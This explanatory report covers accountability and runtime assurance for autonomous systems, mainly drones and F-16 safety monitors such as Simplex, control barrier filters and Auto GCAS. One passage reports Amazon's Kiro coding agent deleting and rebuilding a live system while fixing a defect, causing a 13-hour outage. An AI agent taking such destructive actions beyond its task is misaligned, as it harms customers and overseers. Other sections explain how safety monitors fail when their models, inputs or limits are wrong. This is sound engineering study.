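# Monitoring and auditing the decisions of autonomous systems

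## What changes when an algorithm makes the decision?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some aircraft, cars, trading programs and software agents work this way. Runtime monitoring compares a system's behaviour with stated limits while the system operates. Engineers call this runtime assurance when the monitor can also block, alter or replace an unsafe command. In a post-hoc audit, investigators later reconstruct what the system did, test it against a rule and assign responsibility. Aerospace has used both practices the longest.

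In a hypothetical case, a delivery drone is carrying a parcel across a suburb, out of sight of the company that operates it. Its software detects a fault in one motor, abandons the route and chooses to land on a patch of grass beside a cycle path, without asking anyone. An employee supervising several drones receives notice of the diversion after the descent has begun. The drone hits and injures a cyclist as it lands.

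The cyclist, the company, the manufacturer and the aviation regulator will all want to know roughly the same things:

- Could anyone or anything have stopped the landing?
- What happened, and in what order?
- Did someone break a rule?
- Who answers for the injury?

An investigator would normally begin by questioning the pilot, but a drone has no pilot on board. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, proposed a rule known as Part 108 for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The FAA notes in the proposal, as quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), that drones "do not carry a responsible person" who could keep the flight safe from on board. Primary responsibility would fall on the operating organization rather than on individuals, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes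 comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). "Flight coordinators" would give high-level commands through automated systems. By October 2025, industry groups had objected that this effectively rules out traditional control by a pilot (DLA Piper, 2025). The details may still change before the FAA issues the final rule, which is due by 7 December 2026 according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

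### Authority, responsibility and accountability

In ordinary English, "responsible" can describe whoever chose the landing place, whoever had the job of landing safely, or whoever must now answer to the cyclist. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control* (Blanks, Cook and colleagues), a white paper from a committee of the standards body ASTM International, uses a separate term for each. It defines authority as the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility as the duty to carry an assigned task through to a successful end, and accountability as the obligation to answer for an action.

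A system can have authority and responsibility without being accountable. An autopilot, for example, has limited authority to move the controls and a limited responsibility, such as holding a course. The pilot can take both back during the flight and remains accountable throughout. Blanks and colleagues expect automation to receive much more authority and responsibility in future, but they conclude that only a human or an organization of humans can be accountable. They compare this to an airline that sends an engine to an outside repair shop but is still accountable for whether the shop did the work properly.

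The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because an airline can question a repair shop, demand its paperwork and end its contract, whereas a drone operator can only turn to whoever built the software. Blanks and colleagues seem aware of this difficulty, since they set conditions for making operators answer for automated decisions. Operators need a way to oversee and guide the automation, some insight into how it reaches its decisions, and the ability to configure it to follow their own procedures.

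In *Accountability for AI Enabled Systems used in Critical Decision-making*, Andy Lacher of NASA (2024) proposes an "accountability chain" to work out who answers for what. He breaks a desired outcome into the functions that produce it, then lists for each function the actor that performs it, the tools the actor uses and the party accountable for it. His example is keeping aircraft apart. The pilot does this by looking out in visual flight, and air traffic controllers do it under instrument rules. In the highly automated mode that NASA is exploring, software performs the functions and the operator is accountable for them.

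For the drone, the chain would include detecting the fault, choosing a landing place, checking that the place is clear and descending to it. Lacher names the designer, the maintainer, the operator and the data provider as candidates for accountability, and any of them could plausibly be accountable here. A missed motor inspection would point to the maintainer, and a map without the cycle path would point to the data provider. Lacher offers the method as a possible aid to analysis. It shows where a party must be named, but law, contract and regulation determine which party that is.

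Accountability also needs someone to be accountable to. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about European government, not machines, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

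Each part of the definition excludes something that people often mistake for accountability. If the drone company puts the complete flight log on its website, that is transparency. Bovens considers transparency useful to a forum but insufficient, because nobody in particular has to examine what the company has published. If the regulator can question the company but the answers can have no consequences, the company is only supplying information. Some scholars would count reporting and debate as enough, but Bovens sides with those who require possible consequences. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but may obtain redress. A later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this arrangement from accountability as a virtue, which is what people praise when they call an organization "accountable". The drone case requires the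 arrangement, in which an identifiable person or organization has a duty to explain the landing to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

### Why certification assumes a pilot

In conventional aviation that person is usually easy to find, because the rules assume there is one. Blanks and colleagues point to the US regulation that lets the pilot in command depart from the rules to meet an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action, and holds the pilot accountable for explaining the decision. The regulations give this power to the pilot alone, not to the airline, presumably because no rule-writer can foresee every emergency and the system has to rely on the judgement of a trained person who is there.

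Licensing is based on the same assumption. Airline pilots, for instance, must periodically demonstrate a minimum sharpness of vision, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a system that does not rely on human sight. More fundamentally, aviation divides safety work between an aircraft's manufacturer and its operator. Design assurance covers how the manufacturer designs and builds the aircraft, while operational safety assurance covers the procedures and training that the operator's staff use to make decisions. When software chooses where to land, a decision that used to depend on training becomes part of the product's design, and engineers may have made it years earlier without knowing about this particular cycle path.

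As a partial remedy, Blanks and colleagues suggest that operators could write contingency actions in advance, including some that deviate from the normal rules, and have the regulator approve them as procedures. The operator would then exercise authority over the diversion, though "not in a tactical sense". This would make it easier to establish whether the drone broke a rule, but it would not settle what happens when a drone follows the approved contingency exactly and still hits someone. The white paper also leaves open whether automation should ever have the power to set rules aside.

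### Does responsibility shift to the algorithm?

Some engineers draw a more radical conclusion from the pilot's absence. In *Trustworthy Autonomy through Ethics-Aware Integrity Monitoring*, Khan and Yairi (2025) write that certification has assumed accountable human operators, but that as systems become more autonomous, "responsibility shifts to algorithms". They make this claim in passing, in the introduction to their design for an onboard monitor of ethical rules, and do not argue for it.

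Whether people can delegate responsibility to automation depends on what "responsibility" means. Blanks and colleagues agree that they can in the ASTM sense of a duty to complete an assigned task. The FAA uses the word differently in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) and reaches the opposite conclusion, that responsibility moves to the system designer when automation replaces a human operator. An AI system may have some control over flight functions but, in the agency's words, "is not accountable for anything". The FAA also adopts "avoid personification" as a guiding principle because, in its view, talking about software as a colleague blurs who is responsible for safe operation and encourages pilots to expect the software to fail in the ways a human would.

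A stricter objection is that only authority shifts, because a program cannot be sanctioned. Bovens's definition helps explain why this objection has force. Fines, disciplinary measures and ruined careers work on those who have something to lose, and the drone's software has no money, licence or reputation. If the regulator bans the software, the company bears the loss. Although a company is not human either, a forum can take away its assets and permissions, and US aviation regulations expressly count firms and corporations as "persons".

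A possible reply is that Bovens deliberately wrote "consequences" rather than "sanctions" and included cases where a forum blocks or amends an actor's decision, which a regulator can do to software. But blocking future landings does not explain this one, and the definition also includes a duty to explain and justify. The objection therefore refutes the idea that an algorithm could be accountable, but it does not show that a machine cannot take over a task, which is all that responsibility means in the ASTM paper.

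*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a dispute in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer C$812. The case was simple, involving a single error and a single company.

Several companies are involved with the drone, and even people who agree that software cannot be held responsible for the landing disagree about who should be. The FAA's roadmap assigns responsibility to the designer and maintainer, unless the law places it elsewhere. Blanks and colleagues favour holding the operator responsible, which buys, configures and runs the automation, and the Part 108 proposal also tends to place responsibility there. These positions are compatible if the designer is responsible for whether the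 product meets its requirements and the operator for how it is used. But a badly chosen landing place could be a failure of either kind. Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

### Learned components and AI agents

Often no instruction sent the drone to the grass, which makes the blame harder to divide. Suppose the drone judges landing places with a neural network, a program containing thousands or more adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers give it many pictures of ground, labelled clear or occupied, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes a rule about cyclists. A part that engineers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules is called a learned component.

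The FAA explains why neural networks disrupt the usual engineering methods. Normally engineers derive the requirements for a system from those for the whole aircraft, and the requirements for each item from those for the system. They can then show that every low-level requirement serves a higher one. With a neural network, they can't do this at the lowest level, where the description is the weights themselves, because no one can trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "land only on clear ground". Engineers also struggle to list the ways the network might fail, because they may not be able to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

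The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing as it operates. Investigators can examine the same version the manufacturer tested if the drone's network is fixed, but if it adapts in flight, the version that chose the grass may never have been tested. The FAA treats the assurance of learning systems as a subject for research.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model is trained on large quantities of text to produce more text, and the tools let its output run commands, change files or operate websites. Medsker and Virmani, relying on an incident database and a blog, describe a December 2025 incident involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Asked to fix a defect in a cloud service, Kiro deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the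 outage to user error, saying an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

Medsker and Virmani object that the software's choice to delete was a design failure as well. They also warn against ending an inquiry at the agent's "autonomous behavior", because people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorized its use. The drone can climb, turn, hover or land, but an agent can do anything its tools and permissions allow, so it is harder to write down in advance what the agent must not do.

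### Testing, monitoring and auditing on one timeline

Engineers test a drone before it enters service, a monitor can check it during flight, and investigators can audit it after an accident. The information available changes considerably from one stage to the next.

| | Testing before use | Runtime monitoring | Post-hoc audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | Before approval, and again for each new version | During the flight, within seconds or less | After the landing, over days or years |
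| **Evidence available** | Behaviour in the conditions that testers tried | Current sensor readings and the command about to take effect | Surviving records, wreckage, witnesses and the known outcome |
| **What can still change** | The design, and whether the drone flies at all | The next command | Later designs and rules, compensation, penalties |

Testers have time and can repeat a trial, but they may never have tried a faulty motor near a busy cycle path. The monitor works with the real situation, but only while it unfolds. It could have rejected the landing place if someone had set a minimum distance from people and a sensor had detected the cyclist. Auditors know the cyclist was there, but for the rest they depend largely on what the drone recorded. Auditability, the property of producing and keeping enough trustworthy evidence to reach a verdict, therefore has to be designed in before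 any accident. For AI agents, Medsker and Virmani ask for logs of the actual tool calls, the data accessed and the parameters passed, recorded at the moment of execution rather than reconstructed later.

Data from one stage can also be used in another. Under the FAA's approach, manufacturers monitor how a learned component performs in service and may use the data to train an improved version, which must then go through safety assurance again. This monitoring helps engineers find and correct problems in the deployed product, unlike the onboard check, which might have stopped one landing.

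Khan and Yairi complain that ethical audits of AI are largely retrospective, and they want a "watchdog" that checks decisions as they occur. The case for this is strong when the aim is to prevent injuries. But accountability "basically takes place ex post", according to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, even where a forum watches the actor at work. The same text quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct and being able to sanction it. That list covers three of the questions about the drone. The question of whether anyone or anything could have stopped the landing concerns the seconds before impact, when the supervisor had only just received the notice and only a check on board could have been effective.

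## How can a simple monitor keep a complex controller safe in flight?

An onboard check could have stopped the drone's landing only if it worked when the main software failed. Engineers therefore need better reasons to trust the check than to trust the software, and test flights alone can't provide them.

### Why test flights are not enough

Manufacturers of commercial aircraft must guard against any dangerous failure that is not "extremely improbable", a threshold that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) puts at one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a billion, testers must fly without a failure for so long that a system at exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance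 of doing the same. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives T = ln(20)/λ, or about three billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need around 340 years. One failure during testing would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

A regulator might accept a weaker target for a small drone, but demonstrating even a target a thousand times weaker would take three million hours without a failure. Cars present the same difficulty. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites a figure of 275 million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. The paper adds that any change to the code invalidates this evidence.

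The alternative is to prove mathematically that the software meets its specification, which takes enormous effort. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof over 25 to 30 person-years. The software that plans a drone's route and interprets its camera images would probably be far larger. For systems that rely heavily on machine learning, Jackson and colleagues doubt that any amount of effort would make such a proof feasible.

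In runtime assurance, engineers focus their proof on a simpler mechanism that can overrule the complicated software, and leave the software itself unproven.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic arrangement, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe two controllers that can each steer the same machine, with a monitor and a switch between them. In the drone, each cycle would run as follows:

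1. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or other software that nobody has proved safe, computes the next command.
2. The monitor reads the drone's current state, such as its position and speed, and works out whether the drone could leave its region of safe operation before the next check.
3. If it could not, the switch passes the primary controller's command to the motors.
4. If it could, the switch hands control to the fallback controller, which engineers have certified in advance to keep the drone inside the region.

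The primary controller usually performs better than the fallback, flying faster or using less energy. The fallback only has to be safe, so engineers can keep it simple. Jackson and colleagues find the same idea in the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller for optimized flight and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

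Since the monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works, the drone's manufacturer can replace the neural network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage, but do not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. A rough calculation supports their view. If the primary controller gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, a target of one accident in a billion hours allows the monitor and fallback to fail once in 100,000 interventions. If it gives a dangerous command every hour, they can fail only once in a billion interventions. The calculation also assumes that the monitor and fallback fail independently of the primary controller, which may not be true if they share a sensor or a computer with it.

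The standards body ASTM International standardised this pattern as F3269. The first version, in 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. It describes how to use a monitor, a switch and recovery functions to bound the behaviour of a complex function. Regulators decide separately whether to accept the result.

### Inside the limits but too late to stop

Much depends on how engineers draw the region of safe operation. Hobbs and colleagues begin with the limits themselves, written as functions of the state x, a list of quantities such as positions and velocities. Each function φᵢ(x) is zero or positive as long as the aircraft respects limit number i. The constraint set contains the states in which all the limits hold:

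C_A = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

In one example, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft, so φ is the distance between the two aircraft minus 30. A wingman 31 metres away satisfies the limit, but if it is closing too fast to turn away, it will break the limit a moment later.

For this reason Hobbs and colleagues define a safe set, C_S, inside the constraint set. A safe set has the property of forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it for all later time:

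if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for every t ≥ t₀

Suppose the delivery drone is flying straight towards a fence at 20 metres per second (m/s), and the fallback controller can slow it by 5 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400/10, or 40 metres. If half a second passes before braking begins, the drone covers another 10 metres, so it needs 50 metres in all.

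At 30 metres from the fence, the drone has broken no rule, since the only rule is not to cross the fence. But it can no longer stop in time. If it brakes at once it will reach the fence at 10 m/s, and with the half-second delay it will reach it at about 14 m/s. Only a drone flying at 15 m/s or less could still stop from there, allowing for the delay. In general, a drone at distance d and speed v is in the safe set when

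d ≥ v²/10 + 0.5v

The monitor therefore has to switch controllers while the drone still has 50 metres to spare, because waiting for a violation would be too late. If it checks ten times a second, it has to add 2 metres to that margin for the distance the drone covers between checks.

The formula assumes that the drone can escape only by braking in a straight line. If it could climb over the fence, 30 metres might be enough. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety in this sense is a property of the machine and its controller together, so it has no meaning until someone specifies the controller. They use the term "viability kernel" for the largest safe set that any permitted control could achieve. This set is usually hard to compute, so engineers often settle for the smaller set of states from which one known manoeuvre, such as full braking, will work.

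### Switching and filtering

Full braking at the last moment keeps the drone from hitting the fence, but it also ends the approach and may shake the parcel. Engineers can instead use a filter, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as changing the primary controller's command as little as possible while keeping the system safe.

Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, so that it measures how much room is left. The filter does not simply require h to stay positive. It also limits how quickly h may shrink, by requiring

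dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. With plenty of room left, the drone may use it up quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of loss also approaches zero, so the drone cannot cross the edge.

If the half-second delay is ignored, h for the drone can be d − v²/10, the distance to the fence minus the stopping distance. The table compares what a filter and a switch would require of a drone travelling at 20 m/s, with α set to 0.5 per second.

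| Distance from fence | Switch to fallback | Control barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | No change | May accelerate, by up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | No change | May hold its speed but not accelerate |
| 60 m | No change | Must brake by at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | Full braking, 5 m/s² | Full braking, 5 m/s² |

The filter acts earlier but more gently, and a drone under its control would have slowed down well before 40 metres. If the primary controller is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing. With a larger α, the drone could fly faster for longer but would have to brake harder at the end.

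Filters can also enforce several limits at once, according to Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. Switches generally handle only one or a few, and they can be more conservative. But a filter needs access to low-level commands such as thrust. An engineer who can change only a vehicle's waypoints is limited to switching or to adjusting the instructions sent to the autonomous controller.

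### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force has used a switching monitor on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the system takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the ground is no longer a danger.

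In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, at more than 400 knots. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recount that the turn became a dive and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

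The primary controller in this case was a person, but that did not change how Auto GCAS worked. The system needed only the aircraft's predicted path, the height of the terrain and a manoeuvre that would avoid the ground from the aircraft's position, so it did not have to establish that the pilot was unconscious.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. The counts may differ partly because the sources were last updated at different times.

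Between 1979 and the system's arrival, the Air Force lost 87 F-16s and 69 lives in crashes of this kind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths from such crashes. The saves are good evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but confirming that percentage would also require a matching count of the emergencies in which it failed or the pilot had switched it off.

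Air Combat Command reports that the development tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a single failure. By the same arithmetic that produced the three billion hours, 1,670 successes justify 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 activations, provided the tests resembled real emergencies. That failure rate would be poor for a controller that flies the aircraft all the time, but a system that acts only when the pilot is about to hit the ground is very valuable even at that rate.

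### The VISTA flights

Filters have been used less in full-size aircraft. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe to be the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They installed a system called Guardrails on VISTA, an F-16 the US Air Force modified for experiments, and tested it in fourteen scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base.

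Guardrails needs a model of the aircraft, a function that expresses the aircraft's limits, and a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It uses the model to predict what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre now. The current state counts as safe if the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout the manoeuvre and finish in a smaller set of states where the backup controller can keep it indefinitely.

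The system then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command in proportions set by a number λ (not the failure rate above). At λ = 0 the pilot's command passes unchanged, and at λ = 1 the backup command replaces it. The backup's share grows as the aircraft gets closer to the edge of the safe set. Most filters that use control barrier functions solve a small optimization problem at every step. Blending avoids this, along with some calculations that become very demanding for a model as complicated as an aircraft's.

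The limits covered g-forces, minimum and maximum altitude, and the boundaries of a permitted area, separately and in combination. In some tests the pilot tried to break them. Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails kept the aircraft within the limits in every test.

In all fourteen scenarios, Guardrails supervised a human pilot, not an AI. DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes a separate programme that flies AI-controlled F-16s under human supervision. In principle, the filter works the same way whether a command comes from a person or an AI. But a neural network might produce sequences of commands that no test pilot would try, and some of them could take the aircraft into conditions that the model describes badly. A test with an AI at the controls would show whether this matters.

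In a satellite experiment, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues let a neural network steer a small satellite in orbit. The network had to point a sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It kept the sensor away from the Sun, but the team has left the full analysis of their guardrail for later work, so the flight does not yet show how well a guardrail restrains a network.

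### Checking the fallback during the flight

Classic Simplex relies on a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. When the equations of motion are complicated, there may be no direct way to build one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need for this proof in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their fallback can be unproven or even faulty, because the system checks each of the fallback's plans before relying on it.

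At every step, the primary controller proposes one command. The fallback planner then plans a sequence of commands that starts with this one and ends in a state where the system can remain, such as a standstill. A decision module tests the sequence against a model of the system. If the sequence is safe at all later times, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command in the sequence it stored earlier.

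Suppose the drone, again without the half-second delay, is 43 metres from the fence and flying at 20 m/s. The primary controller proposes to continue for a tenth of a second, and the planner adds full braking after that. The sequence needs 2 metres for the first step and 40 metres for the braking, so it fits, and the drone moves to 41 metres from the fence. The primary controller then proposes to continue for another tenth of a second, but the new sequence would also need 42 metres. The decision module rejects it and starts the braking from the stored sequence, and the drone stops 1 metre from the fence.

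The proof of safety follows from this routine. If the system starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces a plan only with another safe plan, then the system always has a safe plan stored. The proof requires the decision module and its model of the system to be correct, but not either controller.

A decision module could satisfy this theorem by rejecting every proposal, but then the drone would never deliver anything. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency. If every command from the primary controller leaves a safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the decision module always accepts it, then the primary controller remains in control throughout. Real planners will miss some safe plans, so the decision module will sometimes take control from the primary controller unnecessarily.

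In one simulation, neural networks steered a group of F-16s across a circle. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With Black-Box Simplex, fifteen aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a roundabout-like pattern that no one had programmed. These simulations provide little evidence of how the method would cope with real sensors and weather.

### What the guarantee depends on

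Each of these proofs shows that the system will stay within its limits if it behaves as the model describes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee no longer holds when the real system deviates significantly from the model.

A monitor can work exactly as designed and still let the drone hit the fence if its assumptions about braking or the fence's position are wrong. Suppose the monitor starts the fallback 50 metres from the fence, as calculated, but a tailwind reduces the drone's braking from 5 to 4 m/s². The drone will hit the fence at about 9 m/s. If braking is normal but the fence is 5 metres closer than the map shows, the drone will hit it at about 7 m/s.

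Engineers can allow for a range of winds and position errors by requiring the drone to be safe in the worst case. Allowing for both would move this drone's switching point from 50 to 65 metres. The guarantee then holds for any wind and position error within the assumed range, but someone still has to choose that range.

The monitor also depends on its inputs. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared from radar over the sea after its pilot had reported a software anomaly and shown signs of disorientation. The jet was an older model, and Chin (2026), in *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems*, reports that Taiwan's 139 jets of that type do not have Auto GCAS. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warns against assuming that the system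 would have saved the pilot, because it takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed. Such shared dependence undermines any calculation that assumes independent failures.

Cameras and other sensors that rely on learned components can also report a clear path where there is an obstacle, and a monitor that uses the same report will accept it.

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the limits that someone has written down. If the drone's limits cover only fences and altitude, the monitor will let it land on the grass beside a cycle path, although the proof does not establish that this is safe for the cyclist.

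### When there is no safe fallback

A drone with working motors can stop and hover, and a car can usually pull over, but an aeroplane has to keep moving. For a group of fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest a fallback in which all the aircraft fly in separate circles to give people time to intervene. This works only until the fuel runs out, so if the model leaves out fuel, the proof will wrongly imply that the aircraft can circle safely forever.

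Phan and colleagues deal with a similar problem in a ground rover that must never run out of power. Its fallback is to return to the last charging station, and the monitor has to trigger this while the battery still holds enough energy for the journey. The navigation component's fallback mode guarantees that the return will take no more energy than the rover has used since it left the station. Only this mode can guarantee that, so the mission planner and the navigation component have to switch together. If only the mission planner switched, the rover could take a route back that needs more energy than it has left.

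The drone in the opening example has a more serious problem, because one of its motors is faulty. All the proofs assume that the system starts inside the safe set, and a sudden fault can put it outside. If the remaining motors can't hold the drone in the air, every available action ends with it on the ground. A monitor can reject some landing places, such as the grass beside the cycle path, but not all of them. The designers then need a way to rank bad outcomes, or equipment such as a parachute that makes a safer outcome possible.

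Aviation has traditionally filled this gap with a pilot. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 report for NASA by Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, notes that current safety assurance relies on handing authority from the automation to a human when something goes wrong. When the human's role shrinks or disappears, the automation has to deal with those situations itself.

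### The cost of intervening too often

Engineers could make the drone's monitor safer by having it switch at 100 metres instead of 50, but the drone would then brake at many fences it was never going to hit. Unnecessary braking can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. Jackson and colleagues point out that a car must not make an emergency stop on an open highway. They do not consider handing control to the driver a good alternative, because people respond slowly after a long time with nothing to do.

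They describe three properties a monitor should have. It should be verifiable, meaning engineers can prove it correct. It should be tolerant, intervening only when the danger is real. And it should be sensitive, preventing accidents across a wide range of normal conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor for self-driving cars can't have all three.

Their example is a car in a snowstorm. The monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and some of the light bounces off snowflakes. If the monitor brakes whenever 10% of the reflections come from nearby, snow will keep stopping the car on an empty road. The monitor may also miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. Raising the threshold to 90% would prevent most false alarms, but the car would hit many real obstacles. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle would solve both problems, but it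 would probably be too complex to verify.

Jackson and colleagues propose that the main controller should do the difficult work and submit evidence to the monitor. To continue driving, the controller has to select lidar readings that together show a clear path, and the monitor checks that the readings are genuine and close enough together to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. This check is relatively simple, even though finding the right readings may take sophisticated software. Engineers still have to trust the sensors.

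Auto GCAS limits needless interventions by waiting. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it begins the recovery at the last instant that still avoids the ground, so pilots can fly low on purpose without the system taking over. Fighter Sweep recalls that an earlier warning system on the F-16 gave false commands to pull up, though it could not take control. False alarms matter more when a system can move the aircraft, especially if the pilot can turn it off. Pilots at Edwards Air Force Base have a checklist item for checking that Auto GCAS is on.

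## Which rules can a monitor check, and can ethical rules be among them?

A monitor could have protected the cyclist only if it had a rule about people on the ground, written precisely enough for a computer to check. In runtime verification, engineers write such a rule in a formal language, and a tool turns it into a small program, the monitor, which reads events while the drone flies. After each event, the monitor reports whether the drone has satisfied the rule, violated it, or could still do either. Stopping the drone requires another mechanism, such as the switch to a fallback controller in Simplex.

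Some sensible rules never produce a verdict at all, however long the monitor runs.

### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

These rules are usually written in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, including □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". If *zone* means "the drone is inside the prohibited zone" and *home* means "the drone is at its base", then □¬zone is the rule never to enter the zone, and ◇home is the rule to return at some point.

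Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the exact condition for each verdict. Let u be the sequence of events so far and φ the rule. The verdict on φ is

- satisfied, if every way of continuing u forever obeys φ
- violated, if no way of continuing u forever obeys φ
- not yet known, in all other cases.

Once the drone enters the zone, nothing it does later can make □¬zone true, so the verdict is "violated". Until then, the verdict is "not yet known", because the drone could still enter. The verdict on ◇home becomes "satisfied" when the drone reaches its base, but the monitor can never report a violation, because the drone could still return however long it has been away. Adding a deadline lets the monitor detect violations, since a drone that is still away after 30 minutes has broken a rule to return within 30 minutes.

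| Rule | Can events refute it? | Can events confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the zone | Yes, on entry | No |
| Eventually return | No | Yes, on return |
| Return within 30 minutes | Yes, after 30 minutes | Yes, on return |
| Every request eventually gets a reply | No | No |
| Every request gets a reply within 10 seconds | Yes, 10 seconds after an unanswered request | No |

Amjad and colleagues use a common software rule, that every request eventually gets a reply, as their example of a rule for which no monitor is ever useful. Whatever has happened so far, the system could still answer every request from now on, or leave the next one unanswered forever. Other rules can become impossible to check during the flight. Suppose the drone must either charge at the second check or keep coming back to base forever. If it charges at the second check, the monitor reports "satisfied". If it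 doesn't, the verdict depends on whether it keeps coming back forever, which no later event can settle.

Computer scientists call "never enter the zone" a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up after a finite time. "Eventually return" is a liveness property, which no finite sequence of events can refute. The names have little to do with danger, so "never photograph a garden" is a safety property and "eventually help the injured cyclist" is a liveness property. Many rules combine the two. "Stay out of the zone until you reach home" forbids entering the zone on the way, which a monitor can catch, but it also requires the drone to get home eventually, which the monitor can't enforce without a deadline.

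An auditor is better placed than the monitor here because the flight is over. If the record ends with the drone in a river, the auditor can conclude that it did not return. Some variants of temporal logic are meant for completed sequences like this, but Amjad and colleagues consider them unsuitable for a monitor, which receives only the beginning of a longer sequence.

### From a rule to a program

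One common technique rewrites the rule after every event. Suppose a drone must return home within three checks. If it is not home at the first check, the rule becomes "return within two checks", and if it is not home at the second, "return within one". If it is still away at the third, the rule becomes "false" and the monitor reports a violation. Amjad and colleagues proved with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that this technique gives the right verdicts. The theorem assumes that the monitor can always detect when the remaining rule has become trivially true or false. Detecting this can take a lot of computation, so practical monitors may use a faster simplification that misses some cases and leaves the verdict at "not yet known" for longer than necessary.

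A correct verdict may also come too late, as it would for the drone 30 metres from the fence. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore use the monitor to check predicted events as well as past ones. As in Black-Box Simplex, the system simulates a sequence of planned commands before carrying out the first, but it also passes the simulated events to the monitor. It accepts the commands only if they lead back, without a violation, to a region where a backup controller can obey the rule forever.

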